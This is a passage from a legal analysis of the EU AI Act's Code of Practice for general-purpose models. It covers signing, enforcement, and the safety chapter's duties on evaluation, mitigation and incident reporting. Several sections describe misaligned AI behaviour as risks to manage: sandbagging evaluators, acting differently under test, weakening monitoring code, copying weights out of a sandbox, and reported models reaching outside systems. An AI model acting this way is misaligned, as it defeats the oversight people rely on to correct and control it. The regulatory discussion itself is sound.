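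The Act does not say whether a signatory's past reliance on the code would still be safe if the Commission changed its mind, so the answer probably depends on why it did. Suppose the Commission found in 2027 that evaluation methods had improved and the code had not kept up. A signatory that followed the code in 2026 would still have good evidence of compliance for that year, because "state of the art" means the best methods available at the time. But its duty to assess and mitigate a model's risks continues while the model is on the market, so it would soon have to improve its work on existing models too.

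The signatory's position is less secure if the Commission concludes that the code never covered a particular duty. The signatory could fairly reply that the Commission said in 2025 that the code did cover it, but such an opinion does not bind the Commission. Reliance on the opinion would be a strong argument against a severe penalty, but a much weaker one against a finding that the signatory had broken the law.

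The Commission gave signatories a specific assurance for the year before enforcement began. If they did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act. A company could reasonably rely on that assurance in its planning, but it lasted only until August 2026. The adequacy opinion contains nothing as definite about how the AI Office will treat an individual signatory.

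### The objection that the code went beyond the Act

A code can also be open to the opposite criticism, that it covers too much. Ebers made this case against the third draft in April 2025, and gave three examples in Verfassungsblog:

- Providers of models with systemic risk would have to obtain external risk assessments before release, although the Act requires only evaluations that include adversarial testing.
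- Providers would have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether protected content that they used came from a crawler that respected robots.txt.
- They would also have to reduce the risk that products built on their models repeatedly generate infringing content, and prohibit such use in their terms.

Ebers objected to these measures because a code exists to clarify the Act's duties and cannot add to them. He expected the Commission to approve the code by implementing act, and the EU's highest court has repeatedly held that such acts may neither amend nor supplement a law. Approving the draft unchanged would therefore have exceeded the Commission's powers.

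He also criticised the procedure. European standards bodies follow a regulation with detailed rules, while Article 56 contains little detail on how to write a code. In his view, the result was a rushed process with nearly 1,000 participants, led largely by academics without experience of standards or law, and with no oversight from member states. The last point is overstated, since the Board had discussed the third draft two weeks earlier.

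The European Commission replied that the code imposes no obligations, which is legally correct. Ebers had already accepted that companies could in theory use other methods, but argued that in practice the code would shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act.

The Act itself contains better replies. Under Article 56(2), codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which suggests that the legislature did not intend those obligations as a ceiling. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing as one way to carry out adversarial testing, where appropriate. The legislature had thus considered external evaluation as an option, although the draft made it closer to a default.

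The premise of the constitutional argument also no longer holds, because the Commission never adopted an implementing act for the code and no longer has the power to do so. If the Commission adopted common rules, it would face the limit Ebers described, and the rules could not go beyond the Act even slightly. Binding rules might therefore require less of providers than the voluntary code does.

The final text addresses some of the criticism. The third draft had 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for those with systemic-risk models, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final code has 12. Part of that reduction came from merging commitments, but the drafters also dropped the measure on content that others had crawled and, as Paul, Weiss note, cut back the detail on risk frameworks. They kept a measure against infringing output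 and external evaluation for the riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the technology trade association CCIA still thought the code went beyond the Act, and that members of the European Parliament protested at late changes. A second Verfassungsblog article (2025) was more favourable and called the code a necessary step, given how vague the duties were.

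The remaining objection is practical. If a measure goes beyond what the Act requires, the AI Office cannot penalise a signatory merely for leaving it out, because the signatory has broken no legal duty. But the signatory would no longer be following the code on that point and would have to explain why. Many companies will find it easier to carry out the measure than to explain to their regulator why they left it out.

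### Whether anyone can challenge the opinion in court

A company or rightsholder that disagrees with the adequacy opinion would have trouble getting a court to annul it. The EU treaties exclude "recommendations and opinions" from actions for annulment. The courts consider a document's effects as well as its title, but in 2018 the Court of Justice refused to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling because it did not bind anyone. The deadline for bringing a case is about two months, so it passed for the 2025 opinion in the autumn of that year.

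A negative assessment would be easier to challenge than a positive one. Signatories would lose a way to prove compliance that Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give them, and the Commission would be able to adopt common rules. A signatory could argue that these are legal effects, whatever the document is called. The Commission would reply that the signatory's duties remain the same and that it can still prove compliance by other means. No court has decided whether such an assessment has legal effects, and the signatory would also have to show that it directly affected its own legal position.

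National courts offer a more promising route. A judge in a member state who doubts whether an EU measure is valid can refer the question to the Court of Justice, even if the measure is not binding. In 2021 the Court used this procedure to examine guidelines of the European Banking Authority, after finding that nobody could seek their annulment directly. The French banking federation had complained that the guidelines exceeded the authority's powers, a complaint much like Ebers's. A comparable case about the code could begin if a rightsholder sued a model provider and the provider pointed to its copyright policy under the code.

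The Court might also interpret the code itself. It treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and Ebers saw "little doubt" that it would do the same with the code. But the Court's reasoning on standards depended partly on the presumption of conformity, which the code lacks.

The Commission's assessment of the code is most likely to be tested in an enforcement case. If the Commission fined a signatory, the company could challenge the fine in the EU's courts and argue that it had carried out measures the Commission itself had found adequate. The judges would then have to decide what Article 55 requires, and neither the code nor the Commission's assessment of it would bind them.

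## What a provider takes on by signing, and how non-signatories are treated

A company signs the code by filling in a Signatory Form and emailing it to the AI Office. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission asks that someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, sign the form. Any current or potential provider of a general-purpose model can sign. There is no deadline, but the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow the code when the duties began to apply.

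A provider that signs the code is in effect stating publicly how it means to comply with duties it already has. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere". This is closer to the legal position than the form's phrase "authority to bind", which suggests a contract, because a signatory may withdraw at any time and the Commission itself maintains that the code imposes no obligations.

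### Signing by chapter, withdrawing and signing again

A provider can sign some chapters of the code and not others. According to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025), a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the code only for that subject. The Commission mentions opting out of chapters but not of single measures. A provider that objects to one copyright measure must therefore either opt out of the whole chapter or sign it and later explain why it did not follow the measure.

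Article 56(7) of the Act lets providers without systemic-risk models limit themselves to the part of the code on Article 53. They can also sign the safety chapter, but the Commission then expects them to specify which of their models they will apply it to. The Act does not mention signing the safety chapter alone, but the Commission accepts it.

The Commission sets no notice period for withdrawal and does not ask for reasons. A company that withdraws has to prove compliance by other means. It also can't take back what it has told the AI Office about its models, so withdrawing during an investigation would probably achieve little.

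When the text of the code changes, the AI Office will share the new version with signatories and invite them to sign it. The old signature does not carry over, which protects companies from commitments they never accepted. The Commission has not explained what happens to a signatory that declines. It could presumably keep citing the old version for as long as the Commission considered that text adequate, but its position would be weak if the update responded to a new risk. The AI Office can also issue guidance on the code's concepts between its two-yearly reviews of the code. This guidance does not require a new signature, so the AI Office's expectations can change without a change to the text.

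### Who has signed and who has refused

The European Commission's current list has 21 signatories, plus xAI for one chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
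| Publicly refused | Meta |

The list of signatories used to be longer. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies on the first day, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 the following February. An earlier version of the European Commission's official list includes eight small organisations that are no longer on it, among them Accexible, Lawise and Cyber Institute. No large developer has left the list. The Commission does not say why the eight are gone. They may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have concluded that they do not develop models. The Commission also names only signatories that agree to be listed, so a company missing from the list may still have signed.

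Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to Khayat of the French law firm UGGC Avocats. Euronews reported that the company said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code would hold back innovation. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also complained that the code creates legal uncertainty for developers and includes measures that go far beyond the Act. Not signing arguably leaves Meta less certain of what will satisfy the regulator, but the company avoids having to defend each departure from a text it had publicly accepted.

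xAI gave similar reasons for signing only one chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were detrimental to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek do not appear on the list either.

### Whether breaking a commitment breaks the law

A signatory that breaks a commitment in the code does not infringe the Act by that fact alone. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers that infringe the Act or fail to comply with the Commission's formal requests and measures, but it does not list breaking a code commitment as a ground for a fine. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can adopt a decision that binds a provider to commitments it offers during an investigation, but the Act has no comparable provision for commitments made by signing the code.

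The same failure will often breach both the Code and the Act, as when a signatory never reports a serious incident. Late reports are less clear, because the Act requires reporting "without undue delay", while the Code's safety chapter sets fixed deadlines. A signatory that reports a day late has broken its commitment under the Code, but to find a breach of the Act, the AI Office would still have to conclude that the delay was undue. The deadline would be good evidence of what counts as undue, particularly against a company that had accepted it.

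Under Article 89(1), the AI Office can monitor a provider's adherence to the code as one aspect of its compliance with the Act. It can therefore investigate a broken commitment, but it can penalise the provider only if the provider has breached the Act.

A company that advertises its signature may also have to consider consumer law. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, it can be misleading for a trader to tell consumers that it is bound by a code of conduct and then break a firm, verifiable commitment in it, if this is likely to affect what consumers decide to buy. It is uncertain whether this code qualifies, because signatories only declare an intention to adhere and many of the commitments leave room for judgement. A company that mentions its signature only to regulators runs much less risk.

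### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can join a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to make companies apply the code consistently. A document called the Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and list of members. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among those that joined, that the group first met at the end of January 2026, and that it coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research.

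According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office used the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 to explain to members how providers can check their earlier risk assessments by analysing how a released model is used. It also went through a copyright measure on telling rightsholders which web crawlers a provider uses and how those crawlers follow robots.txt.

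The most sensitive subject was "marginal-risk" clauses, which appear in some companies' safety frameworks and let them consider going ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office told members that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Signatories can take this as a warning of how the regulator is likely to react, although it is not a binding interpretation of the code or the Act. A signatory that attended would find it hard to claim later that it did not know the AI Office's view.

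### What the Commission promises signatories and expects of others

In the guidelines, the Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code. It adds that signatories will benefit from "increased trust" because they will be open about the measures they take. Elsewhere, it promises them a lighter administrative burden.

Providers that do not adhere to the code will have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's own measures with those in the code. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how the providers work and will need more detail.

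Only part of this treatment is law.

| Treatment | Basis | Can the Commission change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories may rely on an adequate code | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | No, but it can find the code inadequate |
| Others must show alternative adequate means | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | No |
| The AI Office may monitor adherence to the code | Article 89(1) | No |
| The Commission considers code commitments when it sets a fine | Article 101(1) | No |
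| Enforcement focuses on adherence for signatories | Guidelines | Yes |
| Others may submit a gap analysis | Guidelines | Yes |
| Others may face more requests | Guidelines, using powers in the Act | Yes |

The European Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers that the guidelines "are not legally binding", although it will base its enforcement on them. It has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw them, but until it does, it is not entirely free to disregard them. In a 2005 judgment on cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that an authority which publishes rules on how it will act can't depart from them in an individual case without good reasons. A signatory could use this principle if the AI Office ignored the signatory's adherence to the code altogether. The principle would help much less in an ordinary dispute, because a promise to "focus" on adherence still allows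 the AI Office to consider other things.

The gap analysis gives the code some influence over companies that rejected it. Mätzler infers from the first formal requests for information that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If so, the AI Office expects more than the Act, which requires non-signatories to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, not to follow the chapters of a voluntary code. Meta, for example, could state in its gap analysis that it has not adopted a measure it considers excessive. The AI Office could then ask how Meta deals with the risk, but the omission would not be an infringement.

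### How different the treatment has been so far

Signing has not kept companies from receiving formal requests. The Commission sent the first ones in August 2026. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said some providers had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not cite signing the code as the reason. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

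The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the code, after incidents in which their models gained access to outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The safety chapter also covers these subjects, so the requests are compatible with a promise to focus on adherence. But they suggest that the promise concerns what the AI Office asks about, not whether it uses its formal powers.

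The AI Office also prefers to start informally with all providers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* adds that the Office expects to use formal powers when those talks are not enough. A non-signatory that answers questions fully may therefore fare better than a signatory that does not. Signing gives a provider a head start in these talks, because it and the AI Office already share a list of measures to discuss.

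### The good-faith allowance of the first year

The European Commission described signatories' one clear advantage between August 2025 and August 2026 in three different ways. In the most generous version, the Commission promised in its July 2025 questions and answers on the code that the AI Office would not treat signatories that were late in implementing their commitments as having broken them, or reproach them for violating the Act. The questions and answers on the guidelines repeat only the first assurance.

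The Commission was more cautious in its later questions and answers on signing than in the version published with the code. It wrote that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider signatories that are late in meeting their commitments to have broken them. The Office would still treat them as acting in good faith and work with them. The Commission gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of something that takes time. But the word "necessarily" left the Office free to criticise a signatory that had made no serious attempt. The later version also contains no assurance about the Act itself.

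The two firmer versions expired on 2 August 2026. The cautious version has no end date, but a company signing now would have only a weak argument that it also deserves time to adapt. The Commission justified the allowance by the code's recent publication, but the code is no longer new, and leniency about the code's commitments would not excuse a breach of the Act.

The allowance may still matter for past conduct. Suppose a signatory was late with its cybersecurity measures in early 2026 but had finished them by August. If the Commission tried to fine it for the delay, the signatory could cite the July 2025 assurance, which was specific and came from the authority now in charge of enforcement. Non-signatories had no equally specific assurance. In its guidelines, the Commission invited every provider to tell the AI Office about difficulties in complying, and promised "particular consideration"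 to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk.

Under the guidelines, the Commission also plans to make allowances in enforcement because external evaluation of models is a young field whose methods may at first be inconsistent. This concession applies to signatories and non-signatories alike and has no fixed end date, though it will lose force as the field matures. A provider could still invoke it today if two qualified evaluators reached different conclusions about the same model.

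## What the safety chapter requires and where the state of the art sets the measure

The Safety and Security chapter, the longest part of the code, explains how a signatory can meet Article 55. It contains ten commitments, most of them divided into measures. Some require a signatory to follow a process, such as sending the AI Office a report by a certain date. Others require methods that match the state of the art, and a few require a result, usually that the risk from a model be acceptable. If the AI Office doubts a signatory's work, the type of requirement determines what the signatory has to show.

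Most commitments mix these kinds of duty, so the table gives only the main one.

| Step | Commitment | Main kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | 1 | Match the state of the art |
| Identifying systemic risks | 2 | Follow a process |
| Analysing them | 3 | Match the state of the art |
| Deciding whether they are acceptable | 4 | Reach a result, judged by the provider's own criteria |
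| Safety mitigations | 5 | Reach a result |
| Security mitigations | 6 | Reach a result |
| Reporting on the model | 7 | Follow a process |
| Allocating responsibility | 8 | Follow a process |
| Reporting serious incidents | 9 | Follow a process, with deadlines |
| Keeping records | 10 | Follow a process |

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that can work on software for days without supervision. The provider's engineers will also use the model to maintain their research code. The provider has to take these steps in roughly this order.

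### The framework and the list of risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with the Safety and Security Framework, in which the provider describes how it manages systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, the framework explains when the provider will test its models, which risk levels it distinguishes and what protection each requires. It also includes an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The provider must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so (Measure 1.4).

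These deadlines are easy to check. But the framework must also be "state-of-the-art", and Measure 1.3 requires the provider to keep it so and to review it at least every 12 months once the model is on the market. A framework that met this standard in 2025 could fall below it in 2026 only because others had found better methods.

Commitment 2, on identifying risks, is mostly procedural. The provider compiles its own list of possible risks and adds four that the chapter specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Appendix 1.4, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It names misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause, along with deception,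 self-replication and power-seeking. A provider therefore can't leave alignment out of its assessment just because its model has behaved well so far.

The provider then writes scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). In one scenario, the software model might copy its own weights (its trained parameters) to an outside server. In another, it might weaken the monitoring code that the engineers told it to maintain. A provider that works through the required list and writes sensible scenarios has met Commitment 2, even if none of them covers a harm that later occurs.

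### Evaluating the model

The state of the art matters most in Commitment 3. After gathering background information on each risk, the provider must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate the model, work out how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity (Measures 3.2 to 3.4).

Appendix 3 also requires evaluators to use techniques of this standard to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Because the rule requires minimising the risk, not eliminating it, a provider has not broken it if the model fools evaluators who used the best detection methods available.

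The appendix is stricter about external validity, meaning that a model's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere, which signatories must "ensure". Read literally, this requires a result that nobody can currently promise for loss of control, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The glossary softens the duty by allowing a provider to show external validity through documentation, for instance of how the test environment differs from real use.

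The rules on resources are more concrete. Evaluators need adequate access to the model, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, and a provider that finds none must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

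A provider can use state-of-the-art methods and still know very little about how likely a harm is. Measure 3.4 allows a purely qualitative estimate, such as "moderate", and for loss of control the best available method may produce little more than that.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, the provider writes its own acceptance criteria, but for the four specified risks it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider may also take into account the model's propensities, the chapter's term for tendencies such as misalignment.

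A provider can therefore define its tiers for loss of control entirely by capability, for example by whether a model could evade monitoring if it tried. This works well until a model has that capability. The provider then has to base its case on the model's alignment or on safeguards, which are much harder to measure.

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The provider has to allow for capabilities its tests may have missed, later improvements in the model's capabilities, and safeguards that someone might circumvent. The measure doesn't set a figure, and there is no unit in which to express a margin for loss of control. A provider might instead apply the safeguards for a higher tier before its tests show that the model has reached it.

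Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first make the risks acceptable, which can mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model. The measure has no exception for providers that have already done everything technically possible, or for those whose competitors have released something more dangerous.

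German nuclear law has a similar rule. In its 1978 ruling on the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the authorities could not license a plant if the precautions that science considered necessary were not yet technically possible. But under that rule a public authority decided, whereas Measure 4.2 leaves the decision to the provider. A provider that carefully but wrongly concludes that the risk is acceptable has complied with the measure. To object, the AI Office would have to challenge the criteria, the evidence or the safety margin behind that conclusion.

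### Safety and security mitigations

Commitment 5 requires mitigations that "ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Examples in Measure 5.1 include filtering training data, monitoring outputs, releasing the model in stages and defending against a model that subverts its other safeguards. The measure requires these mitigations to be "appropriate" and does not mention the state of the art.

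Under the glossary's definition, a measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", whether it comes from best practice, the state of the art, or innovative methods that "go beyond the state of the art". The test is therefore whether the mitigation achieves its purpose. If the best known safeguard still leaves an unacceptable risk that the model will escape control, the provider does not meet Commitment 5 by installing it, and Measure 4.2 bars the provider from releasing the model.

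Samwald and colleagues write in their first recital that a signatory will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This exception might cover a small model that can barely use a computer, but a provider could hardly invoke it for a model that works alone for days.

Commitment 6, on security, requires the most concrete results. The provider sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it must keep out (Measure 6.1). These include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They also include insiders, who can include AI models under the glossary's definition. Appendix 4 lists security measures, such as running the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that makes it harder for the model to copy its weights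 elsewhere. A provider may replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective.

### Reporting to the AI Office

The provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market (Measure 7.7). The provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim version without delay. The provider doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model.

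In the report, the provider must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). The provider must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3). The AI Office can use the samples to judge for itself whether the provider interpreted the results correctly.

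Commitment 8 concerns the company's internal organisation. Measure 8.1 is "presumed to be fulfilled" if, among other things, a committee of the board oversees systemic risk and the executive who monitors that risk does not also run research or product development. This presumption helps a signatory show that it followed the measure, but it has no effect on whether the signatory complied with the Act.

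If the model later contributes to a serious incident, Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for an initial report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of rules that protect fundamental rights.

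The period begins when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. To encourage reporting, the chapter's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), the Act's duty to report incidents.

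Suppose the software model tries to copy its weights to an outside server and the sandbox stops it. This is probably a near miss, which the glossary distinguishes from a serious incident, so none of the reporting deadlines would apply. The provider would still have to ask whether the event undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, and if it does, Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report. If the model succeeded, the provider would have five days to report the incident.

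### The different wording of Article 55(1)(a) and (b)

Only one of the Act's four duties for providers of models with systemic risk mentions the state of the art. Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The duty in Article 55(1)(b) to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" does not include that qualifier. The European Parliament and Council left Article 55 unchanged in the Digital Omnibus.

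A provider could argue that the omission makes its duty under (b) lighter, because the legislature would have asked for state-of-the-art mitigations if it had wanted them, so any sensible effort to reduce the risk should be enough. The AI Office could argue that the omission makes the duty stricter. On this reading, a provider complies with (a) by evaluating its model with the best tools, whatever the results, but complies with (b) only if it actually reduces the risk. The quality of its methods is then only evidence that it has done so.

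The AI Office would have the better argument, because mitigating a risk means reducing it, and a safeguard with no effect does not do that, however advanced it is. But (b) cannot require a provider to eliminate every risk, because mitigation usually leaves some risk and the Act expects a code's measures to be proportionate to the risks they address. Article 55 sets no limit on the remaining risk, so the code limits it to what is "acceptable", which the provider defines in its own criteria.

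If the model escaped its developers' control, the provider could defend its evaluations under (a) by showing that nobody had better ones. Under (b), that would be only a partial defence, because the AI Office could still ask why the safeguards failed and whether the provider had good reason to expect them to hold.

### Safeguards against intimate images

Elsewhere in the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explicitly asked for both good methods and good results. The regulation prohibits AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack adequate safeguards. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce"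 the likelihood of such output. An image generator with the best filters on the market would fail this test if users could still easily get around them.

Recital 12 supports only weak inferences about Article 55, because it explains a prohibition on certain AI systems, is not binding, and came two years after Article 55. A provider might infer that Article 55 does not require it to demonstrate that its mitigations work, because the word "demonstrably" does not appear there. The AI Office might infer, more soundly, that the legislature distinguishes between using the best methods and being effective, so that showing safeguards are state-of-the-art is not enough to prove them effective.

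The difference also has a practical reason. Testers can give an image generator ten thousand prompts and count the forbidden pictures, but they have no comparable way to count the situations in which a model would escape control. A duty to demonstrably prevent loss of control might therefore amount to a ban on the most capable models, and nothing in Article 55 suggests that the legislature intended one.

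### Who decides what the state of the art is

The glossary defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The distinction matters because so few companies are involved. The chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter. If the state of the art were just what those companies do, they could keep the standard low by all doing little to assess and mitigate risks.

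But the glossary doesn't specify who identifies the forefront. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the Act nor the code explains how to decide which measures qualify or how to settle competing claims. They argue that the answer should come from scientific debate among independent experts, academics and civil society as well as companies. They propose three criteria: a method should already be technically feasible, its benefits should justify its burden, and outsiders should be able to examine it.

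These criteria would exclude a mathematical proof that a frontier model will never resist shutdown, because nobody can yet produce one. They would also exclude a secret technique if the only evidence for it is the company's own praise. Requiring outside scrutiny is especially useful because the companies that the AI Office supervises do much of the relevant research themselves. Eder and colleagues propose that the AI Office formally assess the state of the art with the help of the Scientific Panel, which would give providers more certainty.

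As the chapter stands, the provider makes the first judgement. Measure 10.1 requires it to record why it chose a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a more innovative one, and to give the AI Office its reasons on request. The AI Office can disagree with the choice, and can also influence it beforehand, because signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. If a dispute ends in a fine, the EU's courts can review the Office's view.

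The European Commission describes the chapter as setting out "concrete state-of-the-art practices". For the security measures in Appendix 4, a signatory largely has to do only what the text says. Measure 3.2, however, requires state-of-the-art evaluations but gives only general examples, such as benchmarks and simulations, so the signatory has to find out for itself which benchmark or simulation meets the standard.

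Adherence to the code is therefore easy to establish for some commitments and open to dispute for others. Anyone with the records can check whether a provider reported an incident within five days. To decide whether its evaluations were state-of-the-art, the AI Office has to compare them with what others knew at the time, and experts may disagree about that. To assess its mitigations, the office has to decide whether the provider was justified in considering the risk acceptable. A signatory can believe that it has followed the code and learn two years later that the AI Office disagrees.

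Providers can depart from common methods without leaving the code. The chapter's recitals treat a provider that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently by other means as advancing the state of the art. But the provider has to demonstrate that result, which is difficult even for established methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world "remains limited". A provider that matches the best current practice can show that it was diligent, but this is much weaker evidence that its model is safe.

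The standard also keeps changing after release. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. A material improvement in evaluation methods can provide such grounds. If researchers publish a better way to detect sandbagging three months after a model's release, the provider may have to test the model again and, if the new results show an unacceptable risk, restrict or withdraw a product that customers already use.

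## Investigations and corrective orders since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act to demand a provider's documents, test its model, and require it to add safeguards or take the model off the market. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce Chapter V, the part of the Act on general-purpose models. A national authority can't open its own case against a provider under Article 55, but it can ask the Commission to act if its own work requires it, for example when investigating a product that uses the model.

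The table gives the powers in the order a case would normally run, based on the Act as Osborne Clarke print it.

| Power | When it is available | What a signature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Article 89(1) | At any time | The AI Office also looks at adherence to the code |
| Complaint by a downstream company, Article 89(2) | The company alleges an infringement and gives reasons | A broken code commitment is evidence but not enough alone |
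| Alert from the Scientific Panel, Article 90 | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria | Nothing |
| Request for information, Article 91 | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance, or the panel needs it for its tasks | The provider should have most of the documents ready |
| Evaluation, Article 92 | Earlier answers were insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Full answers help against the first ground only |
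| Measures, Article 93(1) | It depends on the measure | Adherence is evidence that no further measure is necessary |
| Binding commitments, Article 93(3) | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers them | The code supplies measures to offer |

### How a case begins

The AI Office can monitor a provider without a complaint or a suspicion. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the Office. For instance, the maker of a medical chatbot might complain that the model's provider never gave it the information Article 53 requires. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for believing that the provider infringed them.

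Members of the public have no equivalent right in this part of the Act. The European Commission launched a Complaint Tool that anyone can use, but describes it as a way to report providers of AI systems, not models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traces the tool to Article 85, which concerns complaints to market surveillance authorities. An ordinary user can still write to the AI Office about a model, and the Office can look into the matter on its own initiative.

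People who work with AI providers can also use a confidential whistleblower tool. Article 87 extends the protection of the EU's whistleblower directive to those who report infringements of the Act. This channel may be the most useful of the three for the safety chapter, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a provider ran its evaluations as its report describes.

The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission must inform the AI Board before using its powers in response. The panel does not have to allege that the provider broke the law, so a signatory that fully complies with the code can still be the subject of an alert.

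### Requests for information and structured dialogue

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for a provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they say.

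A signatory of the safety chapter should already have a safety framework, Model Reports and records of why it chose its methods. These documents make the request easier to answer and also give the AI Office detailed statements to check the answers against.

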